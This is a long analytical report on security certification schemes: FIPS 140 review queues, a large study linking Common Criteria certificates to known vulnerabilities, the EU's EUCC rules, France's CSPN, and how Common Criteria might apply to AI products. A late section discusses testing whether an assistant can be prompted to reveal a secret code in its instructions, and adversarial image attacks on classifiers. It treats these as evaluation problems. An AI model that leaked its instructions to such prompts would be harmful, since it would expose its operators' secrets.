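The CMVP could combine shorter reviews with thorough checks of a random sample, so that laboratories never knew which reports would be checked closely. This would work only if a bad result had consequences. NIST's manual provides for suspending a laboratory's accreditation, but the CMVP has a reason to hesitate when its queue is long, because the suspended laboratory's customers would have to take their modules elsewhere and wait even longer. Hiring more reviewers would avoid that problem and shorten the queue without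 reducing scrutiny. The staff numbers about 15, so even a few more would make a noticeable difference.

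## What five thousand certificates show about vulnerabilities

Closer reviews and deeper evaluations are worth their cost only if they make products more secure. In 2006 the GAO criticised NIAP for having no evidence that they did. In *sec-certs* (*Computers & Security*, 2024), Adam Janovsky and five co-authors at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic looked for such evidence. They collected the records of every product on the international Common Criteria portal, 1,631 with active certificates and 3,725 with archived ones, and searched a public database for vulnerabilities in each. An earlier study by Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier (2014) had covered only EAL4+ certificates and matched a small fraction of them to vulnerabilities by hand.

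### Matching products to known flaws

Certificates do not refer to the CVE catalogue in any standard way, so the researchers had to rely on names. For each CVE, NIST's National Vulnerability Database lists the affected products by vendor, name and version, and the researchers' software compared these entries with certificate titles. The vendor had to be identical and the main parts of the version number had to agree, so version 5.1.2 of a product could match an entry for version 5.1. The software then measured how similar the names were and accepted pairs that scored above a chosen threshold.

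Jančár and colleagues give ROCA as an example. The vulnerability's database entry lists version 1.02.013 of Infineon's RSA library, and the title of one chip's certificate includes "optional RSA2048/4096 v1.02.010 or v1.02.013". The match is correct, but a customer's chip may contain the other version or no RSA library.

Two of the researchers checked the software's matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates and found that 89 percent of the matches were correct. They did not measure how many true matches the software missed, but it probably missed many. Only 684 certificates, or 13 percent, matched any product entry in the database, so the software could not find vulnerabilities for the rest.

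The software linked only two vulnerabilities to smart cards, ROCA and the flaw in Google's Titan token, across 23 certificates. Smart-card makers do not report flaws mainly through the CVE catalogue, so the researchers left smart cards out of the statistics that follow. This was reasonable, but it removed about a third of all certificates, including most of those from the deepest evaluations.

### How many flaws, of what kind, and when

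The software found at least one vulnerability for 88 active certificates and 274 archived ones, about 7 percent of the total, which is a lower bound. It found at least one for about half of the 684 certificates with a product entry in the database, although some products may have an entry only because someone reported a flaw in them.

About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date and 41 percent before it. Bakhtina still cited "roughly 6 in 10" in her November 2026 interview with Zorz. The larger share after certification is unsurprising because products stay in use for years.

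The 41 percent looks worse because laboratories are supposed to check for known vulnerabilities, but it may include flaws that the vendor had patched without changing the part of the version number that the software compared. It may also include flaws in functions outside the target of evaluation. The researchers counted every part of a product as evaluated because certification documents describe the boundaries too loosely for software to extract them. They argue that most customers also assume the whole product was evaluated.

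The most common weakness was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes or reads beyond the memory reserved for its data. Poor checking of input and leaks of sensitive information came next. The eight most common weaknesses in a survey of open-source projects, mostly ordinary programming mistakes, were all among the 15 most common in certified products.

The comparison with open-source software covers only the mix of flaws, not their number, so the result would be the same if certified products had half as many flaws of every kind. Many certified products also contain open-source code. *The use of OpenSSL in Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certifications* (Ukrop and Peňáz, 2025) found OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, named in the documents of 1,084 of 6,446 Common Criteria certificates. For operating systems and network equipment, the share was above 35 percent. A document may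 mention OpenSSL without the product using it, but certified products and open-source software probably share some weaknesses.

### Assurance levels and severity

The researchers then examined whether products that had undergone stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They counted vulnerabilities that became public while a product's certificate was valid and measured severity on the standard scale from 0 to 10.

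They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how products rank on one measure, such as assurance level, with how they rank on another, such as average severity. The coefficient is +1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

| Assurance requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
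|---|---|---|
| EAL as a whole | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Scope of version control | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Quality of version control | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Security objectives | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Statement of security requirements | −0.07 | −0.12 |
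| Handling of reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Products with a higher EAL had about as many known vulnerabilities as those with a lower one, but the vulnerabilities were somewhat less severe on average. *sec-certs* calls the correlations with severity, which range from −0.24 to −0.35, "strong", but "moderate" is more accurate. Based on the squared correlations, EAL is associated with about 8 percent of the variation in severity rank, and the best single requirement with about 12 percent.

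The severity figures also come from a small part of the data, because only products with at least one matched vulnerability have an average severity. The published significance levels imply that there were about 200 such products. The near-zero figures for the number of vulnerabilities are hard to interpret because most products had no match and so tied at zero, which keeps the correlation small even if there is a real relationship.

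Version control correlates with severity as strongly as vulnerability assessment does. Better records of product versions seem unlikely to prevent severe flaws as effectively as a search for them. More likely, the requirements rise together in the EAL packages, so a correlation for one partly reflects the others, or all of them reflect something else about the product or its vendor.

The researchers tested only for negative correlations and reported that they had found no positive ones. But the result in the last row of the table, for the handling of reported flaws and the number of vulnerabilities, would have passed their own threshold for significance if they had tested for a positive correlation. Vendors with a good procedure for handling reports may publish more of their flaws. In that case, a low count sometimes reflects unpublished flaws rather than better security.

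The results also changed considerably between versions of the study. In September 2022, Jančár and colleagues, from the same group, reported matches for 615 of 5,107 certificates and correlations of −0.12 with the number of vulnerabilities and −0.15 with their severity. In the later version, the correlation with severity was nearly twice as strong, and the correlation with number had almost disappeared. Different rules for which certificates and vulnerabilities to count could explain these changes, but the changes mean that the exact figures should not be given much weight.

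### Twenty-five maintenance updates

The researchers also read the documents that certifiers publish when they extend a certificate to a changed version of a product. They selected cases in which a vulnerability had become public between the certification and the update, and found 25 that discussed vulnerabilities. Three patterns worried them:

- One vendor had changed its instructions so that a vulnerable feature, switched off by default, would stay off. The feature apparently remained in the product.
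- Another update, three years after certification, repaired three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was first certified.
- Several updates stated that vulnerabilities were outside the target of evaluation, but gave the reasons only in an unpublished analysis by the developer.

Switching off a vulnerable feature can be an adequate response if customers follow the instructions. The three-year delay is harder to defend. The vendors may have been right to exclude some vulnerabilities as outside the target, but customers cannot check. The researchers recommended publishing the analyses, with the CVE number of each vulnerability and the reason for excluding it. The 25 updates do not show how vendors usually behave, because the researchers selected cases that had a vulnerability.

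A vendor can also deal with a flaw by reducing what the certificate covers. Laurenyuk's *Analysis and search for problematic certificates in Common Criteria*, a 2026 bachelor's thesis at Masaryk University, started partly from the case of a Samsung chip that received a French certificate in October 2021 and another the following year. The later certificate describes a "scope reduction following the identification of vulnerability". Reducing the scope may be the only option for a part that cannot be updated, and the French certifier at least disclosed it. But a buyer who sees only the new certificate could mistake it for an improvement.

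Some vendors limit the scope of the evaluation from the start. A certification report for Hikvision network cameras includes the assumption that attackers "have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". A vulnerability in the camera's network connection would therefore not contradict the certificate, although it would matter a great deal to the camera's buyers.

### Does certification improve security?

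In their 2022 talk, Jančár and colleagues acknowledged how far their data fell short of answering this question. They replaced it with an easier one, whether higher assurance levels lead to fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, and then with a still easier one, whether assurance levels correlate with the number or severity of vulnerabilities.

Every product in the data is certified, so there is no uncertified group to compare them with. Even a perfect correlation would only show how stricter evaluation compares with more lenient evaluation. These figures can't show whether being evaluated at any level makes vendors remove half their flaws or has no effect. The study of certified phone apps described earlier had a comparison group, but it covered only 22 apps and a different scheme.

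The number of known vulnerabilities also depends on how many people look for them. A popular operating system attracts researchers and criminals, while a specialised encryption device may have only a few hundred customers and be too expensive for outside researchers to afford. A product can therefore have no known vulnerabilities either because it is secure or because nobody has examined it.

Products certified at high assurance levels also tend to be of different kinds from those certified at low levels. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that smart cards made up 72 percent of active certificates at EAL4 or above. Without smart cards, the remaining products are more alike but still far from identical. For example, American certifications of network equipment carry low assurance grades because NIAP dropped the EALs. Flaws that an attacker can exploit over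 a network get higher scores on the standard severity scale than flaws that require access to the machine. If network equipment also has more of these network-exploitable flaws, the correlation between assurance level and severity would appear even if strict evaluation achieved nothing.

The researchers could have tested this by comparing products within each category, such as firewalls with firewalls, but with only about 200 vulnerable products, the groups would have been small. Many of the certificates also belong to successive versions of the same product, so they are not all independent evidence.

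The data therefore show that some certified products have serious vulnerabilities, including kinds that programmers have known about for decades. They don't show whether strict evaluation prevents some of the worst flaws or has no effect. A better test would compare flaws inside and outside the target of evaluation in the same product, which would hold the vendor and the product's popularity and age constant. Researchers would still have to allow for vendors leaving the riskiest functions out of the target, and they would need a much clearer description of each target's boundary than vendors now publish.

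### Shared chips

The group's later work has mostly studied how flaws spread. For *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues traced 2,712 references among 5,394 certificates and trained software to tell whether each meant a shared component or an earlier version of the same product. About 62 percent of smart cards reused something from another certified product, compared with under 3 percent of products unrelated to smart cards. In November 2023, ten chips were linked in this way to 23 percent of smart cards with valid certificates. One Infineon chip with the ROCA library was linked, directly or indirectly, to 77 other products.

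The researchers examined 15 clusters of related products and read the references to the most connected product in each. In 69 percent of cases, the newer product contained the older one, so not every link passes on a flaw. But a single flaw can affect a large share of smart cards, so the two smart-card vulnerabilities found in the CVE matching are a poor measure of the risk from them. Chips with more links tended to have higher EALs, so the deepest evaluations at least tend to go to the components whose failure would do the most damage.

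Certifiers differ in how strictly they keep old evaluations up to date. German and Dutch rules both require a new assessment of the oldest component in a composite product every 18 months, but 1 percent of Dutch references were to older certificates, compared with 23 percent of German ones. Janovsky and colleagues had no clear explanation for the difference, though some reassessments may have gone unpublished. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products* (2025), added trends in assurance levels and validity periods, but its abstract mentions no new comparison with vulnerabilities.

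### The missing figures for FIPS 140

The group's software also collects FIPS 140 certificates, but there are no comparable statistics for them. *Insights from Automated Large-Scale Analysis of FIPS 140 Certificates*, a conference talk (Janovsky, 2024), listed matching modules to vulnerabilities under "What we're failing at". One example was the STMicroelectronics chip affected by TPM-Fail. The name in the vulnerability database matched that of a validated module, but the firmware versions were different, so matching by name would have linked the flaw to a module that might not have had it.

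Cohney and colleagues avoided this difficulty by searching security policies for fixed keys, but their search could not show whether validated modules have fewer flaws overall than unvalidated ones. Comparing the four FIPS levels would not show this either, because software and hardware modules tend to be at different levels.

Janovsky proposed that NIST and vendors give every module an entry in the format the vulnerability database uses. OpenSSL's developers already list the certificate number for each validated version on a page about vulnerabilities, *CVEs and the FIPS provider*. Under Common Criteria, vendors already have to monitor a vulnerability database for their products, so they probably have a list of relevant entries they could publish with the certificate.

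## Europe's common scheme, and the shorter tests of France and Britain

Since February 2025 the European Union has run its own Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, which legally requires vendors to keep monitoring certified products for vulnerabilities. The EUCC uses the same standard and evaluation methodology as the national schemes it replaces. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out its rules and is based on the Cybersecurity Act, an EU law of 2019. France also offers a much shorter test, while Britain has stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates and developed a different kind of assessment.

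### Substantial and high

Every EUCC certificate is at one of two levels, depending on the grade of its vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN). "Substantial" covers grades 1 and 2, which assume attackers with basic attack potential, and "high" covers grades 3 to 5. A firewall at EAL4 and a smart-card chip that has to withstand attacks with laboratory equipment would both normally qualify as high, although the chip's evaluation is far more demanding. Buyers can tell the two apart because the product's label must show the AVA_VAN grade as well as the level.

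Grades 4 and 5 are mostly reserved for smart cards and hardware in protective casings, such as payment terminals, because European laboratories have agreed on detailed methods for attacking these products. Other products need a listed protection profile or special approval. Vendors may not assess their own products at either level.

Several rules deal with misleading claims. The certificate or the certifier's report must state whether the evaluation covered the whole product or only parts of it, and the vendor may advertise the certificate only within that scope. The regulation also bans the plus sign in ratings such as EAL4+ and requires a list of the additional requirements instead. Trust CB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) still uses "EAL4+", but it names the additions. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), requires the EU's cybersecurity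 agency, ENISA, to publish each security target in English. The certifier's report must also describe any threats relevant to potential users that the product does not counter.

Under these rules, a careful buyer of SanDisk's encrypted drives would have been more likely to notice that nobody had evaluated the program that checked the password. But a vendor can still leave such a program out of the target of evaluation.

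### Who may test and certify

Each member state has a national authority that supervises laboratories and certifiers. These bodies need accreditation to work at the substantial level, and also the authority's permission to work at the high level. Before granting permission, the authority interviews the applicant's staff and reviews at least one pilot project. The permission covers only certain types of product, and the authority must withdraw it if the holder no longer meets the conditions.

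A pilot evaluation is a better test of a laboratory's skill than an audit of its procedures. Mandal and colleagues objected to such audits in ordinary accreditation. However, a laboratory is likely to put its best people on the pilot, and it can renew its permission without doing another.

Certifiers at the high level also have to assess each other at least every five years. Those that work only at the substantial level are exempt. A team of experts from at least two other certifiers, in different countries, normally visits the certifier and examines at least two evaluations. For smart cards and similar hardware, the team also visits the laboratories and questions their evaluators about methods of attack. ENISA publishes the results, including a negative opinion if the certifier does not correct its faults in time. Assessors might go easy on a certifier that will later assess them, but this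 is still much more scrutiny than outsiders could give the laboratory that passed the Ingenico terminal.

The regulation also makes it easier to discipline a laboratory without casting doubt on every certificate that relied on its work. The authority identifies the certificates that the laboratory's misconduct may have affected and can ask a different laboratory to test the products. The certifier then decides separately whether to keep or withdraw each certificate. Authorities may still be reluctant to act against a laboratory they approved.

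### H3C's certificate

On 30 June 2026 the Chinese company H3C received a five-year EUCC certificate at the substantial level for a family of wireless controllers and access points. ENISA's entry, *H3C Wireless Controllers and Access Points* (2026), lists the Spanish company Applus+ as both laboratory and certifier. Applus+ Laboratories confirmed that it had filled both roles, under the supervision of Spain's national authority. This was the first EUCC certificate Applus+ had issued, but an earlier ENISA headline had announced one at the same level from another private Spanish certifier.

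The regulation allows one company to both evaluate and certify a product, and the certificate has to name the laboratory only "where different from the certification body". This weakens the certifier's review as a check on the laboratory. GCHQ had argued that a certifier's involvement would stop laboratories from competing to be lenient, but in this arrangement the reviewers and evaluators work for the same company, which sells both services to vendors. The accreditation standard for certifiers bars anyone who took part in the evaluation from deciding on the certificate. That guards against people approving their own work, but the company still has an interest in keeping the customer.

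H3C's products have the lowest available grades, AVA_VAN 1 and EAL1, with one added requirement, a description of the threats and assumptions. EAL1 understates the testing, because the products also had to meet the international profile for network devices, which prescribes tests for each requirement. In its press release, H3C (2026) described "a rigorous third-party security evaluation" and gave the level as "Substantial". The release did not mention either grade, but it linked to the official entry, where readers can find both.

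Applus+ took only 18 days to issue the certificate after the evaluation ended on 12 June, according to the certification report, which sec-certs has copied. The report gives H3C's application date as 18 December 2026, six months after the certificate was issued. If the year should be 2025, the whole process took a little over six months. The three modules from the FIPS 140 queue discussed earlier each waited longer than that for a reviewer. A private certifier can hire more staff when demand rises, whereas the CMVP has had to manage with a small staff.

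### Duties after certification

The vendor has to give users and researchers a way to report vulnerabilities, and must also look for reports about components its product depends on. It has to analyse the effect of each potential vulnerability on the certified product and, where appropriate, calculate the attack potential that an attacker would need. If the flaw probably means that the product no longer meets the terms of its certificate, the vendor has to report it without undue delay. What happens next depends on the flaw:

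- If only an attacker stronger than the certificate assumes could exploit it, the vendor keeps it under observation.
- If attackers within the certificate's limits could exploit it and the vendor can repair it, the vendor proposes a repair and the certifier reviews the certificate.
- If they could exploit it and the vendor cannot repair it, the certifier has to withdraw the certificate.

EUCLEAK, the timing flaw in Infineon's chips, would not fall into the first group. By the rough calculation given earlier, the attack is within the range that a chip at AVA_VAN.5 must resist. Infineon could fix the library for new chips, but owners of older YubiKeys could not install the fix. A certifier applying the rules strictly would therefore have to withdraw the certificates of the versions that could not be updated.

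The rules also cover flaws in shared components. A chip maker has to warn vendors whose certified products are built on its chip. The certifier informs its national authority, which passes the information to the other authorities and to ENISA, and any authority can ask certifiers to check whether other products have the same flaw. Estonia would probably have learned about ROCA sooner under these rules. But the information sent to an authority must not explain how to exploit the flaw, and it has to include effects on other products only if the certifier knows about them. The 2017 notice about ROCA did not mention Infineon, and a notice under the new rules could be just as hard to interpret.

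For a product that breaks the rules in some other way, the certifier can give the vendor up to 30 days to propose a remedy. It may suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, and the authority can extend the suspension to a total of one year. Meanwhile, the vendor has to stop advertising the product as certified and tell its customers why. Vulnerability analysis has no fixed deadline. It has to take place in a time "appropriate for the exploitability and criticality" of the flaw, which leaves much to the vendor's judgement.

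ENISA must publish whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired. Janovsky and his co-authors had also wanted certifiers to explain why a certificate ended early, but the regulation does not require a public reason for a withdrawal. The vendor then has to register only vulnerabilities that are both publicly known and repaired. If a certifier withdrew a certificate because of a secret flaw that nobody could repair, customers might never learn why.

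### Random checks by the same laboratory

National authorities also have to check a sample of at least 4 percent of certificates each year, chosen by risk. The whole EU has about a hundred certificates, so that is only about four checks a year, though small countries may have to round up. An authority can take the laboratory into account when it chooses, so it could concentrate on one it distrusts.

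The check is not fully independent, because the original certifier conducts it with the help of the original laboratory. The laboratory reuses all earlier results that still apply and concentrates on how the threats have changed. This saves money and draws on the laboratory's knowledge of the product. But reliance on earlier results probably helped EUCLEAK go unnoticed for so long, and a laboratory that overlooked a flaw the first time may well overlook it again. The authority can launch its own investigation if it suspects a product, but a sample is most useful for finding problems that nobody suspects. Sending even one sampled product a year to a different laboratory would also show how consistent the laboratories are.

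### Releasing a patch without losing the certificate

In *Does product certification really work?* (2021), Labelle and Leroy, two officials at the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, acknowledged that certification could discourage vendors from repairing their products, because a modified product usually had to go through most of the evaluation again. The market therefore contained certified products with known vulnerabilities alongside uncertified products that were up to date.

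The EUCC lets a vendor have its method for producing and installing patches evaluated along with the product. The vendor can then release some patches at once, provided it reports them or submits them to the laboratory within five working days.

| Type of patch | When the vendor can release it | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only parts outside the target of evaluation | At once | No change |
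| Makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | At once | The laboratory reviews the patch, and the certifier updates the certificate |
| Repairs a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | At once | The laboratory re-evaluates the product while customers install the patch |
| Makes a major change to repair a less serious vulnerability | No fast route | The certifier reviews the certificate in the ordinary way |

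This would have helped in a case like Yubico's, where the company had to get its corrected firmware certified again. The last row is less satisfactory. A vendor can release a critical repair immediately but must use the slow route for a flaw that is merely serious, so some customers will still have to choose between the patched version and the certified one. A vendor can use the fast route only if its patching method was evaluated at the start.

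The European Commission clarified in December 2025 that whether a change is minor or major depends on its effect on security, not its size. A change that removes an exploitable vulnerability is normally major, and several minor changes can amount to a major one. This addresses the concern that a one-line change can have serious consequences, though the certifier still starts from the vendor's account of the changes.

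### The scheme in late 2026

ANSSI issued the first two certificates about six weeks after the scheme opened, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*. One was for a Thales smart card for tachographs, the devices that Britain and Germany had once argued about with France. The number of certificates since then is uncertain because the language versions of ENISA's website give different counts. A Czech version of ENISA's list had 112 certificates in late July 2026, while a Croatian version, *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, had 99 a month later. Most in the second half of the Croatian list are for smart cards and security chips, with a few for network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Huawei. The EUCC has therefore mostly continued the work European laboratories already did, and has not yet brought in many new kinds of product.

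Vendors had until 27 February 2025 to start a certification under a national Common Criteria scheme in the EU, and the certifier had to finish it within another year. According to atsec, these schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since March 2026. Vendors can still shop among certifiers in different countries under the EUCC, but the certifiers now have to follow one set of rules. Private companies also compete to certify products at the EUCC's "high" assurance level. TrustCB certified NXP smart-card software at that level in August 2025, after an evaluation by SGS Brightsight, and atsec's certification body says it may certify up to AVA_VAN.4.

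Demand for certificates may grow because of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law that sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold in the EU. The EUCC regulation provides for other laws to accept its certificates as evidence of compliance, and ENISA has invited companies to join pilot evaluations that link EUCC certification to the Act. This link would also make a lenient evaluation more valuable to vendors, because the certificate would help them comply with the law as well as win customers.

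The Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act in early 2026. Its aims include wider use of certification schemes and less variation between member states. The proposal does not change the current EUCC rules unless the EU adopts it.

### France's 25-day test

ANSSI introduced its shorter test, CSPN, in 2008 as an alternative to Common Criteria that was better suited to software. The vendor writes a security target, ANSSI checks that it is coherent, and the vendor chooses and pays a licensed laboratory. The laboratory has 25 days to evaluate the product, or 35 if the product uses encryption. ANSSI then decides whether to certify it.

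The evaluators treat the product as a black box, without seeing its source code, and give an expert opinion on how well its security functions would withstand an attack of moderate intensity. They have far fewer days than in a Common Criteria evaluation, but they can spend a larger share of that time on attacks because they do not also have to check development records and design documents.

| | EUCC, substantial | EUCC, high | CSPN |
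|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses and pays the laboratory | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Issues the certificate | Accredited certifier, often private | Public certifier or private one with the authority's permission | ANSSI |
| Attackers considered | Basic attack potential | From slightly above basic to high | "Moderate intensity" |
| Source code | Only if the chosen requirements call for it | Examined in part at EAL4 and above | Not examined |
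| Duration | No fixed limit; H3C probably took about six months | No fixed limit | 25 or 35 days |

Labelle and Leroy write that a French Common Criteria certification takes 6 to 18 months, depending on the product and the level. They consider CSPN, the shorter test, suitable only for simple products, because a laboratory cannot examine everything in 25 days. They work for the agency that runs both schemes, so their admission that CSPN has limits is more credible than their praise for the quality of French certification. They give no figures for how many products fail or how many flaws the laboratories find.

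CSPN gives every laboratory the same fixed number of days, so a laboratory cannot win customers by promising to do less work, as it can in an ordinary evaluation. It can still assign its least inquisitive evaluators. But the limit makes a large product cheaper to certify than it should be, because its evaluators have less time for each part of it.

A test of this kind would have had a good chance of finding the flaws in the encrypted USB drives, which SySS also broke from the outside. Someone with a few weeks and permission to experiment could also have found the paperclip attack on the Ingenico terminal. Such a test would not have found EUCLEAK, because Roche's attack took a long search by a specialist, and a black-box test could not have revealed who knew the secret number behind Dual EC.

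The international arrangement does not cover CSPN certificates, which limits their value to exporters. ANSSI also separates certification from recommendation. To recommend a product to government bodies or operators of vital services, it uses a further procedure called qualification, in which it requires a relevant security target and considers how the vendor handles vulnerabilities. This separation addresses the problem with Windows 2000, which had a certificate for modest claims that buyers could mistake for advice to use the product.

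### Britain's withdrawal and its new tests

Britain, one of the four countries that published ITSEC in 1990, stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019. Its official notice cited limited demand and better uses for its cybersecurity agency's resources. Neither reason is a finding that evaluation did not work, but a government that believed certificates were preventing many serious flaws would probably have kept paying for a few certifiers.

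The agency, now called the National Cyber Security Centre and still part of GCHQ, has since developed Cyber Resilience Testing. Approved commercial facilities assess a connected product against published principles, which the agency breaks down into specific claims. The assessors gather evidence for each claim and consider both how the product behaves and how the vendor develops and maintains it. The result depends more on their judgement than it would with a fixed list of tests. This suits products that have no protection profile, but makes it harder to compare facilities or notice a lenient one.

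Common Criteria evaluations can already include an examination of the developer, such as the Dutch audit of Fortinet's site, but American profiles require little of this. In the case of the intrusion into Juniper's source code, assessors who asked who could change the cryptographic code and who reviewed changes to it would have had a better chance of finding the weakness than testers who looked only at the product.

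## Applying Common Criteria to products that contain AI

Every product described so far follows rules that programmers wrote, so a laboratory can compare each function with its written description. Many products now contain a learned model, such as an image classifier or an assistant that answers questions. The model's behaviour depends on weights, which are numbers that a computer has adjusted by training on examples. Common Criteria has no established way to evaluate that behaviour, and Patel lists this gap among the scheme's open problems.

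### What a security target would have to specify

Many of a firewall's requirements are lists that an evaluator can check one entry at a time, but nobody can list a customer-service AI assistant's replies to every possible prompt. Patel considers it unclear what a functional requirement should state, or what a prescribed test would look like, even for a classifier, which only sorts inputs into categories.

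The security target also has to identify an exact version of the product. After an ordinary software update, a developer can point to the changed lines of code and argue that the rest of the program works as before. Retraining a model changes its weights, which may change any of its answers. The developer can't isolate the change in the same way, so a certifier would have trouble judging whether it was minor enough to extend the certificate.

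Finding vulnerabilities is also harder. Evaluators of a firewall can look up known flaws in its components by name. A model typically fails on inputs that an attacker has altered or on data unlike its training examples, and people find these failures by searching for them. A vendor that built its assistant on another company's model may not know what data that company used to train the model.

Finally, the assistant probably runs on the vendor's own computers. Customers then can't set up an evaluated configuration, because the vendor operates the only copy of the service and may change it weekly or even daily. An evaluation that takes months would end with a certificate for a version nobody can use any more.

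### Three thousand prompts without a leak

A vendor could try to state a requirement statistically. Suppose the assistant has an access code in its instructions and must never reveal it. The laboratory collects a large pool of typical prompts, draws 3,000 of them independently at random, and starts a new conversation with each. The assistant doesn't reveal the code in any of the 3,000 conversations.

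If p is the probability that a random prompt from the pool makes the assistant reveal the code, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The laboratory can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the assistant fails on at most about 0.1 percent of such prompts. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of prompts, so a bound of one in a million would require testing about three million prompts. A service that answers a million prompts a day could leak the code 1,000 times a day and still be within the 0.1 percent bound. The bound also holds only if the laboratory notices every leak, including one in which the assistant translates the code or spells it backwards.

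This is useful evidence about accidental leaks to ordinary users, but an attacker doesn't draw prompts from the pool. Suppose one prompt in ten million makes the assistant reveal the code every time. The laboratory had about a 0.03 percent chance of drawing such a prompt, while an attacker who finds one succeeds at every attempt and can post it online. If the only prompts that work are too strange to be in the pool, no number of random draws will find one. Attackers also learn from each reply and adjust the next prompt, so their attempts are not independent. For a similar reason, statistical tests could not reveal the back door in Dual EC.

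Common Criteria normally deals with deliberate attacks by giving skilled evaluators limited time and equipment. For the assistant, a laboratory might report that two experts failed to extract the code in four weeks. A buyer would learn more about attackers from that than from the 0.1 percent, but no formula converts it into a probability. Attack scoring would also need to change. Once someone has published a working prompt, a layman can repeat the attack in minutes with no special equipment, which would earn no points for exploitation on the smart-card scale described earlier. Finding the prompt would have to earn all 31 points needed to count as high, out of a maximum of 37.

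### Huawei's certificates for MindSpore

One vendor, Huawei, has already written Common Criteria requirements for learned models. Its open-source library MindSpore trains and runs them. *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) records a Dutch certificate at EAL2+ from April 2022, and *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024) records another at EAL4+ two years later. SGS Brightsight, the laboratory that tested FortiOS, did both evaluations.

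Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) defines its own class of requirements for artificial intelligence and does not use a protection profile. The requirements have blanks for the type of model, the method of attack or defence, and the expected accuracy. Huawei filled in the blanks with specific image classifiers, public collections of test images and published attacks.

The attacks alter each pixel slightly, in the direction that increases the model's error. A person would still recognise the image, but the model misclassifies it. The library retrains the model on altered images as a defence. The table gives the percentage of images the models classified correctly.

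| Model and images | Attack | Ordinary images, before defence | Altered images, before defence | Ordinary images, after defence | Altered images, after defence | Pass mark for altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | Five steps | 98.7 | 11.5 | 97.9 | 93.9 | 75.1 |
| ResNet50, small photographs | One step | 94.9 | 16.0 | 85.6 | 60.4 | 48.3 |
| ResNet50, small photographs | Five steps | 94.9 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 43.6 | 34.8 |

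In the last row, the undefended model got about 95 percent of ordinary images right and none of the altered ones. A test on randomly chosen images would not have revealed this weakness. With the defence, the model did considerably better on altered images but made more mistakes on ordinary ones.

Huawei's approach gives a laboratory something definite to test, but each pass mark is 80 percent of the accuracy that Huawei measured. Passing therefore confirms that the library performs roughly as Huawei described, but not that it performs well enough for any particular use. A model that misclassified 65 percent of the altered photographs would pass. An attacker could also use more than five steps or a different method.

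According to Brown, Brightsight's evaluators spent six weeks attacking the protected models with images made by other AI libraries and found no exploitable vulnerability. That is a sensible test of whether the defence works only against Huawei's own attacks.

The evaluation left out much of what makes AI hard to certify. Huawei writes that it concerned general methods of attacking and hardening models, "not the individual models themselves". The certificate therefore does not cover a classifier that a customer builds with MindSpore. The security target also assumes that customers train on trustworthy data, that attackers cannot access the computers, and that nobody retrains a model while it is in use.

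Huawei's publicity could give the impression that the certification covered more than it did. After the first certificate, Huawei announced on the MindSpore website the "World's First Trustworthy AI Framework Certified with CC EAL2+" and listed privacy protection and explainability among the product's capabilities. The certification covered only the functions that generate altered images and harden models against them.

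The certificates also lagged behind the software. Huawei's first draft of the security target for version 1.9 is dated July 2022, 21 months before the certificate was issued. The certificate for version 1.2 is valid until April 2027, according to sec-certs.

### What laboratories can test around the model

Much of an AI product is ordinary software, and existing methods suit it well. For the assistant, they would cover the following functions:

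| Function | What a laboratory can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Whether one customer can open another's conversations, or replace the model | Whether the model repeats confidential material that it had permission to read |
| Encryption | Whether the product correctly encrypts connections and stored weights | Whether the model's answers give secrets away |
| Update signing | Whether the product rejects a model file without the vendor's signature | Whether the vendor's genuine model behaves safely |
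| Logging | Whether the product records prompts, answers and administrators' changes | Whether anyone would recognise an attack in the records |

These tests matter because an attacker who can replace the model can control its output without a clever prompt. They are somewhat harder in the cloud because, as Patel points out, a virtual machine gets its randomness through layers of software that the tenant cannot inspect. A vendor that rents its computers may therefore be unable to explain where the randomness for its encryption keys comes from.

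A vendor can sometimes make an untestable requirement testable by redesigning the product. For example, it could move the access code from the assistant's instructions to a separate program that logs in on the assistant's behalf and never passes the code to the model. No prompt can then make the model repeat the code, and the laboratory only has to check the separate program. This does not work for information that the model needs to read, such as a confidential contract that a user asks it to summarise.

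### Europe's plans for certifying AI

In 2023, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began discussing a feasibility study on certifying AI, according to its *Exploring the Feasibility of EU Cybersecurity Certification in support of New Technologies* (2023). It also set up a working group with the European Commission, member states and the European standards bodies. *AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, January 2025) presented the study's preliminary results. The EUCC, the European Common Criteria scheme, could cover AI if someone developed new requirements, protection profiles and evaluation standards for machine learning. Retraining was among the main difficulties. Pascu called the results encouraging but stressed that the study was not an AI certification scheme. ENISA planned to publish the report in early 2025.

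ENISA's more recent work on new schemes has covered other subjects. It has published a draft scheme for digital identity wallets for public review, and MLex's *Consultation open on EU cybersecurity certification scheme for managed services* (2026) reports a consultation on certifying companies that provide security services.

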